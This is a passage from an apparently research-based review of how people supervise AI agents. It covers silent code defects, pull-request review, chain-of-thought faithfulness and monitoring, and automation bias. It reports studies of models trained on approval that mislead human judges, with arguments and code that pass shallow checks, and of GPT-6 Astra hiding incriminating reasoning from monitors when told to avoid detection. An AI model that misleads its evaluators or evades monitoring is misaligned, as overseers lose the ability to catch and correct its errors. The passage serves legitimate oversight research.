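Tests are another short substitute for the code. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with an expected one. That makes a test easier to read than the list assertion, but it checks only that input. A reviewer can confirm that every test is correct and still not notice that none of them includes a refund.

AI-written tests can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe research on "silent horror" bugs, where tests pass even though the program is, or may be, incorrect. The main cause was faulty assertions in the tests. Other AI-written tests were correct but gave an expected value without explaining it, such as 5 for the largest divisor of 15 other than 15 itself. A reviewer then has to work out the answer independently, which is easy for a divisor but not for a complicated tax calculation.

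If the same agent writes both the program and the tests, it may repeat a misunderstanding in both. An agent that treats refunds like cancellations could write a test that expects a total of $40 after a full refund, and its program would pass. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the agent write the tests and then ran them. The researchers note that this can work if the person understands what the tests cover and what they leave out.

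The two experiments do not show whether reviewing code, tests or assertions works best. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects and recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions, but these figures are not comparable because they come from different tasks. Guessing would identify half of the incorrect assertions but is unlikely to repair a program. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to give the same defects to different groups of reviewers and include the time needed to write and maintain the tests or assertions.

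### From short tasks to large projects

Professional developers usually review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project and may affect dozens of files. Few controlled experiments have tested how well professionals find defects in AI-written pull requests to large projects, so the results from short tasks have to be combined with less direct evidence.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept individual changes to code. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the change to a person or an AI system. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This suggests that people would miss more defects in large projects than in short exercises.

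Large projects also make it harder to choose a relevant check, which was the main difficulty in the silent-defect experiment. Participants in that experiment had a complete list of requirements and a single function to examine. In a large project, a defect may depend on a file the reviewer has not opened or a requirement nobody has written down. Silent defects are also likely to be less frequent than in the experiment, where they occurred in one task in three, so reviewers have less reason to expect them.

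Other differences favour professionals. They may know the project well, have a large collection of existing tests and ask colleagues for help. They also have more to lose if they miss a defect, whereas one participant in the silent-defect experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Professionals may well miss defects and have misplaced confidence too, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

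Professionals report being more careful with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. When asked what evidence is sufficient, 55% included working through critical cases themselves for AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code. This kind of check exposes the missing refund if the reviewer thinks of the right case.

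The share who said they would withhold approval if they were still uncertain was also higher for AI-written changes (44%) than for human-written ones (19%). This caution helps only if reviewers feel uncertain when they should. In the silent-defect experiment, people who missed a defect usually felt confident, so a rule to stop when in doubt would have prevented few of their mistakes. The survey also relies on what practitioners say they do, not on observations of their reviews.

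Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked about code changes that had passed a project's automated checks. Respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI system had written it. The difference was greatest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. Their caution makes sense because refactoring can have side effects that the existing checks do not cover. But the question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned explanation by a person, so the survey may overstate the difference.

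*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared accepted pull requests from agents and people in real projects by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. In most of the periods examined, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often their changes caused bugs. This method counts only bugs that somebody later found and fixed, so it misses defects that nobody has noticed. It also covers only accepted pull requests, so the result may mean that agents wrote code as reliable as people's, or that reviewers rejected more of the agents' faulty changes.

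However, human review can't account for all of the result. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, many agent-written pull requests receive no human review. A silent defect in one of these only has to pass the automated checks, and every silent defect in the experiment passed them.

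## Explanations, stated reasoning and answers trained to win approval

Agents usually give reasons for what they do. A plan may explain each step, and many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. A good reason for taking a step is not evidence that the agent carried it out properly, but a supervisor may be tempted to judge the work by these reasons because they are easier to read than code or a long trace.

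### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a person judge an AI system's answer only as far as it lets them verify that answer. In one of their examples, an AI system claims that a maze has a route to the exit. If the system doesn't show the route, a person must either solve the maze or trust the claim. If it highlights the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route.

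In the database example, the agent might defend deleting the old copy early by saying that an abandoned copy of customers' details is a security risk. That is true, and it may even be why the agent chose that order, but it does not help the supervisor find out whether the new copy is complete, the way a report comparing the two copies would.

Fok and Weld listed 29 cases from published studies in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and explanations. They looked for "complementary performance", where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five cases, including Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three it also occurred when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

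The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld developed their theory to account for these results, and they themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would deliberately vary how much effort checking takes.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran such a test with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer.

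As before, let *b* be the share of work that is unsound, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, and *M* the loss from a missed error, measured here in time. Ignoring false alarms, a check saves *b* × *d* × *M* on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If one plan in ten is unsound, the check catches half of the errors, and a missed error takes two hours to repair, checking saves six minutes per plan. A supervisor would be right to skip a 20-minute check, but an explanation that shortened it to five minutes would make it worthwhile. However, supervisors act on their own estimate of *b*, so one who thinks the agent almost never errs may skip the five-minute check too.

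In the experiments, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was generally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they saw a highlighted path. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, the path made no clear difference.
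- A path written out in words ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a highlighted one in the two larger sizes, and did no better than showing no path.
- When the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- People attached a higher money value to explanations that were easier to understand, and to explanations for harder mazes.

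The blue path's perfect result comes from only 15 people. The software also had to detect that the path crossed a wall before it could colour the path, and software that can do that could simply reject the answer.

The other results have a related limit, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault in its explanation. An agent that guesses a ticket price can still explain its calculation without any visible fault. The experiments therefore show that people use an easy way to catch errors when they have one, but not how often an agent's explanation provides one.

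### Chain of thought and faithfulness

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Writing it tends to make the answer more accurate. People also read it as a record of how the model reached the answer, which it may not be. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Faithfulness is separate from correctness. Suppose a user hints that they expect the answer to be B, and the hint leads the model to choose B. If the model then writes a valid argument for B without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is correct but unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cautiously compares models with people, whose brains run many processes in parallel but who experience their thinking as a single sequence.

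Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to judging a single answer. A valid proof establishes a theorem no matter how its author found it. But an agent's supervisor often has to judge the process too. If the agent deleted an old database for a reason missing from its stated reasoning, the supervisor cannot predict whether it will do the same next month.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain of thought influenced later parts. They took 30 texts that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written about school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the others and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

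The researchers then gave 80 university graduates 50 questions. For each question, participants had to pick the only one of four marked earlier sentences that had influenced a later sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

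One question asks which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depends on. The reasoning is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model began a question about what to find first. A reader might instead expect the answer to be the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

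The example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting a sentence may not reveal that a fact matters if the fact appears elsewhere, and here the model could still get the distance from the original problem. The models solved all the problems correctly, so the experiment does not show that readers would miss a wrong calculation. The experiment is evidence against using the text to reconstruct how a model works, at least for simple problems and these two models. Participants did much better with DeepSeek-R1's text (38%) than with Qwen-3's (21%), so the result may not apply equally to other models.

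Supervisors often can't read the model's original reasoning text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. A summary can leave out the sentence that would have raised a doubt.

### Finding errors in stated reasoning

A reader who cannot tell what caused an answer may still notice a mistake in the reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people and text from GPT-5. They compared six formats, including a bare answer, an ordinary chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem split into smaller ones. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts. To test error detection, they put one error into each of 42 texts, either a wrong calculation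 or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

Participants preferred the formats based on plans and smaller problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors with the ordinary chain of thought. They also raised more false alarms with the preferred formats, which they trusted highly and were less willing to verify. As in Balepur and colleagues' experiment with plans, preference poorly predicted usefulness. Because each error was visible in the text, the results provide little evidence about wrong answers whose stated reasoning looks correct.

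Missing steps were especially hard to notice in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where participants detected few of them, perhaps because readers fill in an unstated step themselves. Participants who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more also found fewer errors, which suggests their trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning.

Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check an answer. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different material with the answers. The rejection rates in the table follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures they report:

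| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The full chain of thought | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted 76% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 61% and 53% for people who saw just the answer. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, and differed mainly in being more inclined to accept an answer.

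All five groups judged poorly, with accuracy between 54% and 60%, and the groups were too small for a reliable ranking of the explanations. Fok and Weld's theory predicts such weak results when people cannot verify an answer. Reasoning text and summaries seemed most useful to people familiar with a problem, which also fits the theory, since these people were better able to check the steps.

A supervisor who has to catch errors may still prefer to see arguments both for and against an answer. People who saw both rejected more wrong answers than any other group, and an argument against the answer gives the reader something specific to check.

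### What GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals

AI companies also check chains of thought for misbehaviour, usually with another AI system. Monitorability is how well this works. Gizmodo reports that in 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, called such monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents.

The most recent evidence supports calling monitorability "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Finding nothing suspicious there is therefore less reassuring than it was with Sol.

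Less revealing reasoning does not mean worse behaviour, as OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's findings about monitorability come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they do not show how often Astra's reasoning leaves out something important in ordinary work. OpenAI was also testing its own product. The company says it still wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring but concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

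Future models may put even less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts objected to Astra's use of a looped Transformer, a design that can run the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its computing between written words. They feared that other companies would take the design further until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

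### When approval is the reward

Training can also affect how easily people spot a model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they look right, the model can get a higher reward either by answering correctly or by making wrong answers more convincing.

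The size of the two incentives depends on the people who judge. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of answers that people approve is then

approval = *p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment with assertions, *d* was 49% and *f* was 26%. At those rates, if half of the answers are right, people approve 62.5% of all answers. Raising the share of right answers by ten percentage points raises approval by 2.3 points, because *d* and *f* differ by only 23 points. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that the detection rate falls by ten points, raises approval by five points. Judges with poor sensitivity therefore give little reward for being right, though the calculation does not show which change is easier for a model to learn.

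In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and could consult the passage and an argument by the model. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained one reading model with a reward designed for the task and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

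| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Detection rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved, although people approved more of their answers. The detection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain the decline. Less effort does not explain it either, because the reading group used its full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

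Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test a participant wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

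The programming reward helps explain this. Participants in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. A program could earn the full reward and still fail on every harder case. In the billing example, the equivalent would be rewarding any program that correctly adds two charges, even if it doesn't subtract refunds.

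### A dispute about the training

The experiment became a standard example of models learning to mislead people through ordinary training, but its training was unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading task. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

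Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the general reward, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories made a large difference. But the reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy in that version either, so the other changes also mattered.

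They did not repeat the part with human judges, so it is unknown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes easier to spot. They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the training program had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as realistic because human evaluators often have limited information too. This is true of some supervision, since someone who rates an agent's closing message without opening the database rewards a convincing message, much as the reward model did. But the experiment is then evidence about training with badly informed judges and does not show that RLHF in general has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has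 led to misleading behaviour in real products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training.

Both papers suggest that better information would help. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being actually correct, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This training requires a reliable way to check what is correct, which is missing for much of what agents do. It can also make answers harder to read, which is the problem prover–verifier games are designed to solve.

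### A useful window or unearned confidence?

Stated reasoning can reveal problems that the answer hides. If an agent writes that it can no longer compare the two databases and will only check that the new one opens, the supervisor learns that the check is inadequate. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Eight of the nine users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they reviewed a model's stated reasoning sometimes or often, though the researchers had deliberately recruited people familiar with such models.

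Sceptics reply that most readers gain confidence without becoming better judges. Palod and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones when they saw each kind separately. Comments on assertions and the trace interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also seemed to raise confidence without helping people catch more errors.

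The evidence conflicts less than the two positions suggest, because much of it concerns different uses of the text. Levy and colleagues' experiment counts against using a chain of thought to work out what caused an answer, but a person can find a wrong calculation in the text without knowing what caused the answer. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies in an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Stated reasoning can therefore help people when its faults are visible, and training for approval may be harmful partly because it removes visible faults.

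A supervisor has more reason to act on a problem in an agent's stated reasoning than to feel reassured when none appears. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 runs are unsound, the reasoning reveals the problem in six of them, and the supervisor notices all six with no false alarms. Of the remaining 94 runs, four are unsound, so reading the reasoning has lowered the risk from 10% to about 4%. If a newer model's reasoning reveals only two of the ten, eight of the remaining 98 runs are unsound, and the risk is still about 8%. The reasoning may look equally convincing in both cases, so the supervisor can't tell from reading it how far the risk has fallen.

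## Attention, workload and skill

Good evidence about an agent's work is no use to a supervisor who doesn't look at it, is too tired to follow it or wouldn't recognise a fault. Psychologists have studied these problems since the 1940s in people who watch radar screens, fly aircraft and run factories. Much of the current writing on supervising AI agents draws on that work, although some of the findings have not yet been repeated with agents.

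### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence. Complacency means checking a machine too rarely because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced them largely to attention. People with several things to do neglect the one that the machine seems to be handling.

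In 1993, Parasuraman and two colleagues showed that people supervising an automatic system can become complacent. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People did well when monitoring for malfunctions was their only task.

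The 2010 review concluded that experts can be as prone to these problems as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevents automation bias.

People who use agents often work under similar conditions, doing something else while the agent runs. Before the experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

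In experiments with agents, people also confidently accepted faulty work, but the experiments don't show that they did so because a machine produced it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an AI label made no clear difference.

### Loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over can require more skill than the routine work did, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She based her argument on industrial experience and psychology and reported no experiment of her own.

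The evidence on AI is strongest for the next generation of supervisors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. The assistance impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average did not make them significantly more efficient. People who review agents' code need to be able to read and debug it.

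That experiment concerns people who never acquired a skill. The best-known evidence on experts who may be losing one comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the aid, doctors found adenomas in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop. The evidence on AI agents is mainly people's own impressions. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, one person said their own coding skills were "getting rusty".

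### Decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare jumps of twice the usual length. In his results, published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the rest of a two-hour session. Taking a half-hour break after each half-hour of watching largely prevented the decline.

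The fall in refusals over a session in Anthropic's experiment looks similar, but the early and late figures come from different people. A permission prompt also differs from Mackworth's dial because the supervisor has to answer it every time. A tired supervisor can't overlook the prompt but can click without reading it. Watching an agent work for an hour in case it goes wrong is closer to Mackworth's task, but no published experiment seems to track how many errors people catch as such a session goes on.

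### Rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggested that rarity mainly makes people need more evidence before they say something is there and give up the search sooner.

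Hasty keypresses may also have caused some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) removed the effect by letting people take back their last answer, though other researchers found that this helped less with harder images.

If supervisors of agents behaved like Wolfe's participants, a more reliable agent would still be safer, but by less than the drop in its error rate. Among 1,000 plans of which 100 are unsound, a supervisor who misses 16% of the unsound plans lets 16 through. If developers reduce the unsound plans to 10 and the supervisor then misses 30% of them, three get through. That is about a fifth as many as before, although the agent makes only a tenth as many errors.

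The size of the effect among people supervising AI systems is unknown. Wolfe's participants knew what a tool looked like, whereas a supervisor often has to notice a fault that nobody has described. It is reasonable to infer that supervisors miss more errors when errors are rare, but testing this would require giving people the same unsound work mixed with different amounts of sound work.

### The effort of checking

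A supervisor who stays alert still has to do the checking. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting help from the same language model with having no AI help, using 60 people who each did three Python tasks. The help lowered workload, saved time and made the programs more correct. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, and an index of "verification load", calculated from traces of people's work including failures, rewritten code and pauses, accounted for part of the rise.

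This analysis does not show that a lighter load would have kept people less tired. The index may also count useful effort as a burden, including pauses when people who fixed silent defects were probably reading and thinking. A tool that eliminated all such pauses might also eliminate some checking. The three short tasks provide little evidence about someone who reviews agents' work every day.

People may not notice the extra effort of using AI help. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help raised the workload of understanding code, whatever the size of the code or the reader's experience, but participants' own ratings did not show the increase. The paper's explanation is that readers, who still have to understand the code, take on a second task of writing prompts, reading long replies and comparing them with the code.

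Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, report the opposite for a coding agent. The agent cut 24 developers' average workload by 57% and their time by 62%, but the correctness of their code did not significantly improve. Workload was measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, a kind of self-report that cannot detect the hidden effort, according to *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. The developers had also moved from working with the agent to supervising it passively. Someone who has stopped checking will also report a light load, so a low score could mean either that the agent made checking easy or that hardly anyone checked.

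Being responsible for AI output can lead people to check it more closely. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners described the extra work of verifying and justifying AI output. One said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it".

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. (Merging a pull request adds the proposed change to the program.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happened, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

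The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then its total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
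| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did more work in total, although the percentage of pull requests with a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the period. At these rates, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

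The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that the company merged stayed flat. If people had been catching many serious defects and nothing had replaced them, the company should have had to undo more changes. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same code repository than with a new feature.

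These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they have several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people no longer looked for. The human reviews that no longer took place may have caught few defects anyway. Or defects may have got through without anyone noticing yet, since a company reverses a change only after someone finds fault with it. The merge rate is particularly weak evidence, because more lenient reviewing would also raise it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

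Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. However, the company applied the label itself and may have used it on safer changes. It also placed no limit on employees' use of AI tools and had many new projects, so results may differ at other companies.

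### Conflicting trends in other projects

Human review of agent-written code in public software projects has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if people now review more changes but review each one less thoroughly.

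Whether agents' work appears to get more or less independent review than people's work also depends on whether researchers treat the developer who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person to examine the change. Studies disagree about how much discussion agents' changes receive. Agarwal and colleagues found less than for people's changes, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than people's changes did.

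Averages can also hide the influence of a few prolific contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers are less likely to know what a change could break.

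### Errors that people see

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* found that people used an AI system less the more errors they saw it make. In this Microsoft experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 577 people worked on diagrams with a system that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. A supervisor might therefore not treat an error on an easy task as a stronger warning than an error on a hard one, though one experiment with diagrams isn't enough to establish this.

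The experiment measured how much people used the system, not how well they checked it. Still, it suggests a problem for supervisors of agents, who judge an agent by the errors they notice. If a supervisor catches a share *d* of the errors, an agent with an error rate of *b* appears to have a rate of only *b* × *d*.

In the earlier example, one plan in ten was unsound and checking saved an average of six minutes per plan. A supervisor who has noticed only half of the errors will estimate the saving at three minutes and skip a five-minute check that is worth making. The supervisor may correct this mistake if the missed errors soon cause trouble, but not if the damage appears months later or in someone else's department.

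A visible error can restore attention. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Their later experiment did not make clear how long such alertness lasts.

### How developers supervise

An effective supervisor starts by asking what could go wrong in this particular task, which many participants in the silent-defect experiment did not do. For the customer database, the copying tool might damage accented letters. The supervisor then needs a test that would reveal the damage, such as looking up a customer called Núñez in both databases. Counting the records would not reveal it. If the new database shows "N??ez", the supervisor has to recognize that this violates the requirement that every record arrive unchanged, rather than dismiss it as a display problem.

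Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 13 of whom had programmed for seven years or more. Earlier research on oversight had focused on monitoring the run and reviewing the outcome, but these developers also set limits in advance and planned with the agent. Setting limits and planning let developers prevent errors that would be hard to find later, and require attention while developers still have a clear idea of the task.

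The developers also took shortcuts, especially because they found agents' code hard to review. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, others treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

A shortcut like this is sensible if the tests cover the requirements and a missed error would do little harm. It doesn't catch silent defects, which pass the tests. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, because nobody checked the developers' judgements against ground truth. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users, so other people may supervise differently.

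### Can people learn to review?

In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35), after they had seen how their first three solutions had performed. This is the most encouraging result on learning, but everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks, or simply discovering that the agent could be wrong, might explain the improvement. If we treat the cases as independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 46 percentage points. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

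Experience with agents, by contrast, was not measurably associated with success. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But there is also good reason to expect little benefit. In everyday use, supervisors seldom find out about the errors they missed, so they may approve many actions without getting better at spotting errors.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found signs that encountering a particular failure helps people notice it. They described ways agents go wrong to 73 experienced users. People who had encountered a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it plausible but had not encountered it. However, the second group would include anyone who had experienced the failure without noticing it, so the difference may arise because people who notice a failure more easily are more likely to report encountering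 it. Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If they are right, relying on experience to teach supervisors to notice those failures would be slow and harmful.

Supervisors can learn more easily from errors planted in the plans they review. Wolfe and colleagues later reduced misses of rare targets by inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback. An employer could similarly start a review session with a few plans, half of them unsound, and tell the supervisor which faults they missed. This might correct a supervisor who had become too ready to accept plans. It would do less for someone who doesn't know enough about databases to recognise the fault.

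### Forcing people to think

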